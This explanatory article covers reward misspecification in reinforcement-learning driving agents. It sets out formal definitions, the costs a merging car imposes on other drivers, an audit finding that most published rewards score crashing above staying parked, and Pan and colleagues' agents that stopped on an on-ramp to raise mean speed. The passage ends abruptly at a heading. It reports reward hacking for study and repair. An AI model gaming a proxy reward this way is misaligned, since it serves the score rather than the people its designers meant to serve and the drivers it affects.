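# Reward misspecification in human-guided driving agents

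## Driving rewards, interactive traffic and human supervision

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. A driving agent trained this way controls a car, usually in a simulator, and a rule called the *reward function* gives it a numerical score after each step of the drive. Over many drives, the training procedure adjusts the agent's behaviour to achieve the highest total score it can find. Reward misspecification occurs when the reward function omits or distorts something that the designers or other road users care about, so that the driving with the highest score is not the driving they want.

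A rough reward function may be enough on an empty road. In dense traffic, a car makes progress partly by influencing what other drivers do, and a reward function that measures only the car's own outcomes omits the burden on those drivers. People can supply some of the missing information by recording their own driving for the agent to learn from, comparing segments of driving, or taking over when the agent makes a mistake.

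### Policy, reward and return

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. It takes in a state (the positions and speeds of the cars, the shape of the road, the signals) and gives a probability for each possible action, such as braking or steering left. One drive under a policy produces a *trajectory*, written τ, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard definitions. The reward function R attaches a number to each step, given the state, the action and the state that follows. The *return* of a drive is the sum of those numbers:

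$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

No two drives meet the same traffic, so training seeks the largest *expected return*, the average over all the drives that a policy π would produce from starting situations drawn from some distribution D:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,D}\,[G(\tau)]$$

Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so that a reward ten seconds away counts for less than the same reward now. Planning and control engineers usually minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

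The outcome of an ideal training procedure depends only on how J ranks policies, so the size of a collision penalty matters only relative to the other rewards. A penalty of 100 is severe if finishing the trip earns 10 but trivial if it earns 10,000. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that driving researchers mostly build their rewards by adding up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, with or without weights. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so a scrape at walking pace is penalized as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

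### What makes a reward misspecified

The reward that would express what the people concerned want from the driving is the *true reward*. Usually nobody has written it down. Training uses a *proxy reward* in its place. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a definition that makes the gap between them precise. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the proxy, and let π* with a subscript be the best policy under the reward in the subscript. The proxy is misspecified if

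$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r})<J_r(\pi^*_r)$$

Both sides are expected returns under the true reward. The left side is the return of the policy that is best under the proxy, and the right side is the return of the best available policy. If the left side is smaller, even perfect training on the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the best available one.

Under this definition, a proxy can be correctly specified even if its reward values differ from the true ones. For example, doubling every reward does not change the best policy. Whether a proxy is misspecified also depends on the environment. The same proxy can be correctly specified on an empty road and misspecified when the car has to enter a full lane, because the policies favoured by the proxy's omission involve pushing other drivers aside, which is only possible when other drivers are present.

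The definition concerns the best policy under the proxy, which is not always the policy that training produces. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, demonstrates this with an agent in a small simulated world that should avoid pits. When the designers set the reward for falling into a pit at +20, falling in became the best policy, and the agent learned to do it in all ten training runs. At +5 the agent also went for the pit, but it had learned badly, because avoiding the pit remains the best policy until the reward exceeds about 7.8. The designers at first blamed the reward in the +5 case too. The two agents behave alike, and only calculating the best policy distinguishes them. Nobody can do that calculation exactly for a car in traffic, so it is hard to tell whether the reward or the training caused any single bad manoeuvre.

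*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring itself is flawed from cases where the scoring is reasonable but the agent finds a bug or gap in its training environment, and concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a reward that somebody else wrote. A merge that makes the other driver brake supports their objection, because there is no bug for the agent to find.

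### Wrong weights, wrong measures, wrong scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards, including one for a simulated highway merge, and sorted the faults into three kinds.

*Misweighting* means that the proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. For example, people may want short journeys and low carbon emissions, and the reward may represent emissions by penalising acceleration. If the penalty is too small, the agent burns a lot of fuel to save a few seconds. Such errors are hard to avoid because the terms come in different units, so designers must decide, for instance, how many seconds of delay one hard stop is worth. Abouelazm and colleagues note that designers have no intuitive guide to the balance, and that the best weights may change with the manoeuvre.

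An *ontological* error is a wrong measure of the right concept. Congestion, for example, can be measured by average travel time or by average speed. The two measures usually agree, but they diverge when a policy can speed up many cars by holding back a few. A stopped car lowers the average speed by a limited amount, while its travel time keeps growing for as long as it waits.

The third kind is an error of *scope*, in which the measure is sound but covers too small an area or too short a time. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways, because monitoring every road costs too much, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Similarly, a reward calculated over only the first few seconds after a lane change would leave out the queue that later forms behind the car.

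These types of error overlap, and a quantity that the designer leaves out altogether is hard to classify. Knox and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work on AI safety that omitting an attribute expresses indifference to it. For example, a reward with a term for progress but none for the passenger's experience can produce a car that lurches. One could treat the missing term as having a weight of zero, but Pan and colleagues classed a missing political cost as an ontological error in their simulation of epidemic policy. When the missing quantity is the trouble a car causes its neighbours, scope seems the most useful description, because the reward measures delay and discomfort in one vehicle while the manoeuvre spreads them over several.

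### When the next state depends on the other driver

Researchers use "interaction" for very different degrees of mutual influence. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a geometric definition, under which two vehicles are in an interactive scenario if their planned paths intersect. This includes two cars on crossing roads at a traffic light, even though their drivers can ignore each other. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) adopt a narrower definition from the traffic researcher Markkula and his co-authors. It requires that the behaviour of at least two road users appear to be influenced by the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time. The two cars at the traffic light usually don't meet this definition, because the light determines who goes.

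A *strongly interactive scenario* is narrower still: a traffic situation in which each driver's best action depends on how the others respond. The formal core of it appears in Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*. Let x be the state of the traffic, u with subscript R the robot car's action and u with subscript H the human driver's. Then

$$x^{t+1}=f(x^t,u_R^t,u_H^t),\qquad \mathbf{u}_H=g(x^t,\mathbf{u}_R)$$

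In the first equation, the next state depends on the actions of both the human and the robot. The second, where bold symbols denote whole plans over a short horizon, makes the human's plan a response to the robot's. The robot's action therefore affects the outcome through its own motion and through the human's reaction. To choose a plan, the robot predicts the human's response to each candidate, adds up its own cost given that response, and picks the plan with the lowest total. When the robot follows another car at a distance on an open road, the response g hardly varies, because the driver in front does much the same whatever happens behind. In a merge, however, a metre's difference in the robot's position may determine whether the driver behind brakes or closes the gap.

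To make this computable, Sun and colleagues assume that the car knows the human's cost function and that the human responds to the car without trying to influence it. In practice, drivers do try to influence the cars around them. Wang and colleagues describe traffic as a closed loop, in which each driver's action informs the next driver's decision, which in turn changes the situation the first driver faces.

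Traffic is interactive when drivers influence one another, and two cars can run side by side for a mile without this happening. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) measure this influence in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*. They alter one vehicle's path in a recorded scene and calculate how far the change shifts a model's predictions of the vehicles' paths. Their best version of the measure ranked scenes much as people did, with a correlation above 0.82 with a model fitted to human comparisons. By this measure, fewer than one in ten scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, are significantly interactive. A reward can therefore look sound on most recorded driving but have hardly been tested in situations where the other driver's response matters.

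The dense merge is the standard example. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) simulates traffic so congested that a car can merge before its lane ends only if another driver makes room, and the car does not know beforehand how friendly the other drivers are. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) illustrates a similar case in an urban simulator, where a planner that tested how cooperative its neighbours were completed the merge, while four comparison planners stayed cautious or found no opening. This is a single illustrated merge, and the developers of the successful planner also built the other four, but the result matches common driving experience. The law gives little guidance because, as Wang and colleagues observe, it forbids collisions but does not specify how drivers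 should cooperate or compete to create a gap, so drivers rely on custom.

### Costs that fall on other drivers

*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) uses a typical reward for such a merge. It combines a large penalty for a collision, a positive reward for being in the target lane, and a small positive reward for staying near the lane's centre. Only the collision penalty takes the other car into account. If the merging car cuts in and the driver behind avoids a collision by braking hard, the merging car receives no penalty, because the reward does not measure the other driver's braking.

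This gap mattered little with older planning methods, which predicted where people would go and stayed out of the way, so even a selfish reward produced a timid car. Newer planners model how people will respond to the car. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes a car whose model predicts that a human will yield if the car merges in front and accelerate otherwise, so the car can merge to make the human yield. Sun and colleagues report that cars with such planners had begun to cut people off and to inch into intersections to go first. They argue that the cost function matters more as planners improve.

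An example with invented points illustrates the mechanism. A car at the end of a ramp can wait, negotiate a gap by edging over until a driver makes room, or force its way in. Waiting earns 0 points, negotiating earns 8, and forcing earns 10 because it is faster than negotiating. Forcing also carries a small risk of a crash, which lowers its expected score by 1 point.

| Action | Points for merging | Expected collision cost | Return under the proxy | Charge for another driver's hard braking | Return with the charge |
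|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Force | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Forcing is the best policy under the proxy reward, with 9 points. A penalty of 5 for making another driver brake hard lowers its score to 4, which makes negotiating the best policy, with 8. If the reward with the penalty is the true one, the proxy meets the formal definition of misspecification, because the policy that maximizes it scores 4 under the true reward instead of 8.

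Any penalty above 1 would have worked in this example, so the designer does not need to find an exact figure, but the penalty can also be too large. Suppose that even a negotiated merge makes another driver brake hard one time in ten. A penalty of 5 then lowers the expected reward for negotiating by half a point, which does not change the best policy. A penalty of 100 lowers it by 10 points, to −2, and the best policy becomes waiting at the end of the ramp indefinitely.

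There is also the matter of what to charge for. Sun and colleagues charge the car for the *increase* in the human driver's cost over some alternative, and give it no bonus for making the human better off than that:

$$C^{\text{court}}=\max\{0,\;C_H-C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

A weight sets how much this courtesy term counts against the car's own cost. In simulated lane changes, a higher weight made the car leave a larger gap, or merge behind the human if the human was approaching fast enough. The alternative used as a baseline for the human's cost could be a road without the robot car, one where the robot car does everything it can to help, or one where it carries on as before. When a human was waiting to turn right across its path, the car slowed down under the first two baselines and went first under the third. A designer who counts costs to others must therefore still decide what those others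 were entitled to, and driving data alone can't settle that.

Traffic modellers have long used a cruder version of the same idea. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes a model, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes", that weighs the acceleration a driver gains by changing lanes against the acceleration the drivers behind lose. A politeness factor, typically between 0 and 0.5, sets how much the other drivers' losses count, and a separate limit rules out changes that would make the new follower brake too hard. Braking is only the easiest burden on other drivers to measure. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) points out that regulations and safety standards for automated cars cover crashes and traffic law but not the mental effort these cars demand from the people driving around them.

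### Learning a reward from people

Designers can write a reward by hand, as in every example so far, and tune its weights until the car behaves. They can also infer one from what people do or say. A *demonstration* is a recorded stretch of human driving. A *preference* is a person's judgement that one stretch of driving is better than another. To get from either of these to a reward takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is that they tend towards trajectories with a high return without always hitting on the best. In its common form the probability of a trajectory rises with the exponential of its return:

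$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{G(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{G(\tau')}}$$

The sum runs over all the trajectories the person could have chosen. The choice is nearly certain when one trajectory's return is much higher than the rest, and nearly random when the returns are close. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change the choice probabilities, so only differences in return can be inferred from the person's choices.

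*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses this model in reverse, searching for the reward function that would have made the demonstrations most probable. In the ramp example, ignoring the option to wait, if recorded drivers negotiated three times out of four and forced their way in once, the model implies that negotiating had a higher return by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. Without a penalty for hard braking, negotiating had a return 1 point lower than forcing in, so these drivers behave as though making somebody brake hard carried a penalty of about 2.1 points. If they had forced their way in half the time, the inferred penalty would have been 1 point. The method recovers how much the merging drivers cared about the drivers they merged in front of, which may differ from how much those drivers would have wanted them to care.

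With only two trajectories to choose between, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, as is standard, for preferences:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first trajectory. Someone who judges by the reward with the charge of 5 compares 8 points with 4 and will prefer the negotiated merge about 98 times in 100. Under the proxy, the comparison is 8 against 9, and the predicted share is 27 in 100. A run of judgements favouring the negotiated merge is thus strong evidence against the proxy. Fitting a reward to preferences means adjusting it until its predicted shares match people's judgements.

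Both routes still depend on the designer. Knox and colleagues note that these methods have traditionally learned only the weights for a list of attributes someone chose in advance. If the list omits braking by the car behind, demonstrations cannot give that braking its own weight. Neural networks can do without the list, but nobody can check a learned reward against a true reward that hasn't been written down.

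Takeovers are a third kind of evidence from people. A *supervisor* watches the agent drive, during training or in use, and takes control when something looks wrong. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) separates each takeover into two signals. It uses the decision to step in to adjust the reward, and the driving that follows as a demonstration for the agent to learn from. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) drops the hand-written reward, on the grounds that the aim was always to put human preference into the driving. Without that reward, what the agent learns about forcing another driver to brake depends on whether the supervisor noticed and thought it worth taking over.

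## An audit of hand-built rewards in published driving research

The reward in the ramp example lacked one penalty, for another driver's braking. Knox and colleagues looked for cruder faults in reward functions that researchers had written by hand, used for training and published. They gathered 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, and the other six came from respected venues that specialise in automated driving.

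By their own account, they chose ten of the 19 arbitrarily for close study. They tried to reconstruct the whole training problem for each: the reward formula, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a drive. Only one paper stated all of this, so for the other nine the auditors wrote to the authors. Some gaps remained even then. One first author did not know how many simulated seconds a time step lasted, which matters because a reward given at every step adds up to twice as much per kilometre if the steps are half as long.

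### The eight checks

The audit consists of eight "sanity checks". Five of them require only the reward function and some arithmetic or reflection. The other three also require knowing how a trained agent behaves (the fourth check), how the reward was tuned (the seventh) or what the published account of the training problem contains (the eighth). A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, and one that fails any of the last four may have one.

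| Check | What the designer looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| 2. Preference ordering | Two drives that the reward ranks in the opposite order to people | 7 of 9 failed |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving still scores as well as staying parked | All 9 too lenient |
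| 4. Learnable loopholes | A bad habit in the trained agent that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome people care about that has no term | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | One outcome that two terms both measure | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward made to improve the agent's results | 8 of the 8 groups that described their process |
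| 8. Incomplete description | Gaps in the published account of the training problem | 9 of 10 |

The fifth check would catch the missing penalty for braking if the designer thought of other drivers when listing what matters. An example of the sixth is a reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, which penalizes the same damage twice.

### Rewards for ways of driving

*Reward shaping* supplements rewards for outcomes, such as arriving, with rewards for behaviour that the designer thinks will help, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Designers of driving rewards are tempted to use it because the outcomes come late. An agent trained from scratch may crash many times before it first reaches a destination, and until then it learns nothing from a reward for arriving.

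Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping. The rewards in these papers encouraged the car to stay near the lane's centre, steer straight, overtake, or keep its distance from other vehicles. One penalised having the turn signal on. These are all rules of thumb, and it is easy to think of situations where following them would be bad driving. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian at the roadside behaves erratically.

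Terms for real outcomes also conflict with one another. A fuel penalty, for example, discourages hard acceleration even when accelerating would avoid a crash. The auditors argue that these conflicts differ from those caused by shaping because people do want to save fuel, so with the right weights a trade between fuel and safety can leave them better off overall. A shaping reward for staying centred is different because nobody wants a centred car for its own sake. An agent that gives up something valuable to stay centred makes the drive worse, whatever weight the designer chose.

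Distinguishing the two kinds of term is partly a matter of judgement. Two other papers had terms that the auditors thought defensible. One rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane, which is the law in some US states. The remaining four papers used no reward shaping.

The best-known safe way to shape a reward, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, gives each state a score and gives the agent the change in that score at every step. Without discounting, the changes over a whole drive add up to the last score minus the first, so an agent that circles back to where it was gains nothing. If every drive also ends on the same score, the total is the same whatever the agent does. The shaping can then speed up learning without changing which policy is best, a property called *policy invariance*.

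Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping. None of them claimed this or any similar guarantee, and none separated the shaping from the reward for outcomes. Only two acknowledged the shaping. One of these, on a racing game, reported that the cars did not take the best line through the track, partly because the shaping held them to the centre. This is also the mild loophole that the audit found under the fourth check. Only three of the eight papers reported the return their trained agents achieved. For the other five, a reader cannot tell whether frequent crashes came from the reward or from the training.

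### A crash compared with a parked car

People find it hard to put a number on a drive but often easy to say which of two is better. The second check uses this. If people agree that drive A is worse than drive B, the reward function should give A a lower return:

$$\tau_A\prec\tau_B\iff G(\tau_A)<G(\tau_B)$$

The auditors compared two drives. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the second, it never leaves its parking place. They expected everyone to prefer the second. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards; collisions seemed to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine rewards gave the drive with the crash the higher return. The table shows the auditors' estimates for four of these seven and, in the last row, for one of the two that passed. CARLA is an open driving simulator that many of the papers used.

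| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward, 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA, 125 m | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Camera-based driving in CARLA, 1 km | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway with a bonus for overtaking, 1 km | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Left turn at an intersection, 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In CARLA's original reward, the car earns one point for each metre of progress and loses at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. The progress term rewards the change in distance covered, as safe shaping can, but it differs from safe shaping because drives can end on different scores. A car that crashes at 500 metres keeps its 500 points. In the roundabout task, the car loses 10 points for a collision and can earn 5 points every tenth of a second, so it can make up for a crash with a fifth of a second of good driving.

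These figures assume, for example, that the car drove perfectly until it crashed, which raises the return of the crashing drive. The margins are large enough that this assumption does not change the results. Under CARLA's original reward, crashing anywhere beyond about the first three metres earns a higher return than staying parked. The auditors also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted later rewards during training. Including it would not change the finding for the seven rewards, because the progress comes before the crash, so discounting shrinks the penalty more than the reward for progress. A stronger objection is that one of the seven is the reward for the racing game, to which the auditors themselves say real-world safety standards do not apply.

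### How much crashing a reward allows

Ranking a certain crash below a parked car is a low bar. Real driving always carries some risk, and the third check asks how much of it a reward function allows. Suppose that a policy completes the trip with probability *p* and otherwise crashes halfway. At one value of *p*, its expected return equals the return for staying parked:

$$G_{\text{park}}=p\,G_{\text{trip}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

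This is the *indifference point*. A policy that crashes more often scores worse than a car that never moves, and one that crashes less often scores better. Rearranging gives the number of completed trips per crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{G_{\text{park}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{trip}}-G_{\text{park}}}$$

Each crash also comes with the half trip that led up to it. If a full trip has length *L*, the distance driven per crash at the indifference point is therefore

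$$K=L\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a 10 km trip that earns 100 points, spread evenly along the way. Staying parked earns 0, and a crash costs a penalty *P*. A car that crashes at the midpoint has earned 50 points, so its return is 50 − *P*. Then

$$K=10\left(\frac{P-50}{100}+\frac{1}{2}\right)=\frac{P}{10}\ \text{km per crash}$$

The car earns 10 points per kilometre, so it takes *P*/10 kilometres of driving to pay for one crash. A penalty of 1,000 looks severe beside a trip worth 100, yet under it a policy that crashes every 100 km scores as well as leaving the car at home. (Below a penalty of 50, the reward fails the second check and there is no indifference point to find.)

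Only two of the nine rewards had an indifference point. For the left turn in the table, it is about five completed turns per crash (9.1 divided by 1.8), or 0.11 km per crash. The other reward, for driving among pedestrians, penalizes a collision in proportion to the square of the speed plus a constant, and its indifference point is 1.02 km per crash.

Knox and colleagues compared the rewards with human driving, using police-reported crashes in the United States. They took the crash rate of drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to account for illegal drunkenness. The resulting estimate for a drunk teenager is roughly one crash every 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The strictest, with a threshold of 1.02 km per crash, would score driving above parking even for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times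 as often as the drunk teenager. In the invented example, the crash penalty would have to be about 20,000 points to require driving as safe as the drunk teenager's, and 37 times that to match the same teenager sober.

The comparison is rough. Both rewards come from tasks only 20 to 40 metres long, set at intersections or curves, where crashes cluster, and a simulator counts bumps that no driver would report to the police. The result also depends on how long the parked car loses points for wasted time. The auditors penalized it for 120 seconds in the pedestrian task; using 60 seconds would raise the figure from 1.02 to about 3.2 km. But the gap is three orders of magnitude, so it would remain even with considerable error.

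### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from moving?

A designer might reply that the penalties are small because an agent crashes constantly early in training. In the invented example, an agent that crashes every 20 km earns more reward by staying parked than by driving if the penalty is above 200. If it stays parked, it never learns to drive well enough to make driving worthwhile.

*DriveMind* (2025), a paper on rewards that use vision-language models, reports that agents trained with one of the older methods it used for comparison settled on speeds near zero. The reward penalized collisions but did not reward progress, so standing still was the best policy. The result is therefore weak evidence about a large penalty set against a proper reward for arriving. Another of the comparison methods is more relevant to the objection. It used a richer reward, and its large safety penalties made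 the agents overly cautious.

Knox and colleagues accept that agents can get stuck in this way. They propose either starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or raising the collision penalty during training. In the second approach, the true reward would have a realistic penalty from the outset, and the designer would temporarily soften it while the agent learned. Once the penalty reached its full value, the shaping would end and the best policy would be the one the true reward defines. They add that a low fixed penalty doesn't solve the designer's problem for long. Whether a penalty discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the agent currently drives, so the right training value keeps changing as the agent improves, even though what people want from the car stays the same. Knox and colleagues report no experiment showing that an agent can learn under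 a penalty at the human level, and they list this as work for others.

### Tuning the reward until the agent behaves

Eight of the ten author groups told the auditors how they had designed their rewards. All eight had added up some terms, trained an agent, watched what it did, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. This may explain why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, such as an agent driving in circles to collect progress points, since the designers would have seen the circling and patched the reward.

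Tuning a reward this way fits it to one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training. A designer who then trains for longer, or on other roads, is using the reward in conditions where nobody has checked its effects. The process also biases comparisons between algorithms in favour of the one the designer used while tuning. The auditors don't object to tuning a shaping term that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, or to correcting the reward because the agent's behaviour taught the designer something about what people want.

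When the audit appeared, its authors knew of no research on the consequences of this habit. Several of them later studied it in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), observing experts as they designed rewards under controlled conditions, and found that the rewards overfitted. The experts also tended to judge each action in each situation on its own, whereas the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. In the roundabout reward, for example, losing ten points for a collision and gaining at most five for a good speed seem sensible when each moment is judged alone, but the agent can earn the speed reward ten times a second, so the total can outweigh the collision penalty within a second.

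Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, trained an agent to control a car's speed on a simulated street with traffic lights and pedestrians. They set their three main reward values (plus 2 for obeying a rule, minus 10 for unsafe behaviour, minus 50 for a severe violation) by "empirical fine-tuning". An earlier version penalised the car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light. With a long distance the car stopped too early, and with a short one it escaped the penalty and learned to break the rule. They replaced the distance with an imaginary stationary car at the stop line, which the agent treats as traffic ahead. The final reward deducts 10 points at each one-second step for stopping without reason, so six seconds of needless waiting loses more points than a crash. Even so, neither of their two driving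 modes produced a collision in 25 test runs, on a street where the car could not change lanes.

### Later reviews and rewards

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues covers much of the same material and reaches similar conclusions, but it is not fully independent evidence because it includes at least seven of the audited papers. Nine of the papers it covers left out comfort entirely, and none adjusted the reward to the driving context. A typical speed term, for instance, targets the speed limit regardless of traffic. The reviewers repeat a warning that if the reward penalizes lost time and something blocks the road for long enough, hitting it can bring the agent a smaller penalty than waiting.

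They found no method in the literature for validating a driving reward apart from the eight checks, and they doubt that people can apply the checks by hand in complex traffic. No one can list every behaviour that a reward might encourage. They suggest searching for failures automatically with software that generates dangerous scenarios. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the second check with a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of sets of drives matches one person's ranking. The measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

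Shaping remains common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists rewards for heading and for smooth steering among those regularly used, and *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still penalises distance from the lane's centre. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises designers to use fewer terms, because each added term makes tuning harder and may conflict with the others.

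*CaRL* (2025) goes furthest in that direction. Its reward is the share of the route completed at each step, multiplied by penalty factors, minus 1.0 for a collision or for running a red light. This simple design comes much closer to rewarding outcomes, but the collision penalty is no larger than the reward for completing one route, so it would still be very lenient by the third check.

### The checks applied to a highway reward from 2026

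Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, trained simulated cars and trucks by *self-play*, in which one policy drives all the vehicles and learns from their encounters. The aim is to supply realistic traffic for testing automated vehicles, not to drive passengers. Their paper describes the reward in enough detail to apply the checks to it. The analysis below is the writer's own, and neither group of researchers has endorsed it.

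By the end of training, a vehicle earns 3.3 points for reaching its goal at the right speed and heading. It loses 2.69 for causing a collision, and at every step it loses 0.07 for each metre per second it is off its assigned speed. Each trip covers 50 to 130 metres. The paper does not give the length of a time step, the number of steps in a training drive or the discount factor, and these omissions count as a warning under the eighth check.

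The reward uses shaping better than most in the audit. A term for progress towards the goal helps the vehicles early in training and fades to zero by the end, while the collision penalty rises from 1.0 to 2.69. The auditors recommended this kind of schedule. It seems to help, since the success rate on recorded highway scenes fell from 96.3% to 83.9% without it, although that comparison also removed a switch to denser traffic with more lane changes late in training. But the reward keeps one shaping term to the end, a heading term meant to make vehicles change lanes in good time.

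The result of the second check depends on what "parked" means on a highway. A car standing still in its lane with an assigned speed of 25 metres per second loses 1.75 points per step, so after two steps its score is lower than if it had caused a crash. When Knox and colleagues audited the highway paper, they used a car that never set out and scored 0. The reward passes by that standard, because a crash scores −2.69.

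It then fails the third check. Dividing 2.69 by 3.3 gives 0.82 completed trips per crash, and adding the half trip gives about 1.3 trip lengths, or between 66 and 171 metres per collision. This calculation assumes that each collision is penalised once and ends the drive, and it ignores a small reward for staying in lane. The trained vehicles crash far less often than that, with a collision rate of 0.7% in the recorded scenes. An indifference point is the most risk that could be worth taking if the vehicle had no safer way to arrive, but there usually is a safer way that gives up very little reward.

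The audit's test drives cannot represent a merge into dense traffic, where the safer choice loses reward, because none of them includes another driver who responds. A reward could rank the parked car above the crash, require human-level safety, and still have no penalty for making another driver brake. Two new drives can test the highway reward for this. In the first, a car cuts in at its assigned speed, the driver behind brakes hard, and the car earns the full 3.3 points. In the second, the car slows by 5 metres per second for 20 steps, lets the other driver pass, and merges behind. It loses 7 points in the process and finishes with −3.7.

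Most people would rank these drives in the opposite order. The collision rule does not correct the ranking either, because it assigns fault to the vehicle behind whenever one is clearly in front, so a car that cuts in and is hit from the rear receives no penalty. This may not be a flaw for simulated traffic, since Qiu and colleagues want aggressive cut-ins for stress tests. To use the second check on a car meant for passengers, a designer would have to include a second driver in the test drives and decide how much braking the merging car may cause.

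## A highway merge in which mean speed stood in for travel time

A reward that takes every car on the road into account can still produce bad driving. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys but based the reward on the average speed of all the traffic. The agents learned to raise that average by stopping on an on-ramp and staying there. The researchers had chosen the faulty measure deliberately, to find out whether more capable agents exploit such faults more.

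### The simulated highway and its drivers

The experiments ran in Flow, software that connects reinforcement learning to the traffic simulator SUMO. One road layout was a highway joined by an on-ramp. Another was a bottleneck where four lanes narrowed to two and then to one. In both, most of the cars imitated human drivers, and a single policy controlled the few automated ones.

For each automated car, the policy takes in the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and outputs an acceleration. Its inputs therefore cover only small patches of the road, although its reward depends on traffic well beyond them.

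The simulated humans follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people follow the car in front. In its usual form, a driver's acceleration is

$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *v* is the driver's speed, *v*₀ the desired speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead, and *s*\* the desired gap, which grows with speed and with how fast the driver is approaching that car. The constant *a* is the driver's maximum acceleration. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the driver speeds up to *v*₀. As the gap shrinks, the last term grows until the driver brakes.

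The formula does not include cars behind or alongside. A driver who follows it brakes for a car that has merged in front, but never opens a gap out of courtesy or closes one out of annoyance. The simulation captures how a merge slows the highway but omits the negotiation that makes real merges hard, so its results are little evidence of how an agent would treat drivers who resist.

### Four faulty rewards

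Pan and colleagues tested four proxy rewards for traffic, covering all three kinds of error they distinguish (wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong scope). For each proxy, they trained policies of many sizes and compared the proxy reward with the true reward.

| Proxy reward | Kind of error | Result as the policy grew |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No misalignment |
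| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | True reward fell, with a sudden change |
| Mean speed in place of journey time | Ontological | True reward fell, with a sudden change |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | True reward fell, with a sudden change |

The first row shows that a faulty reward can be harmless. The researchers also tested five proxies outside traffic, in simulations of epidemic policy and insulin dosing and in an Atari game. Two led to misalignment, one of them suddenly. Three of the four sudden changes therefore came from traffic, so they may not be typical of reinforcement learning in general.

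### How a stopped car raises the average

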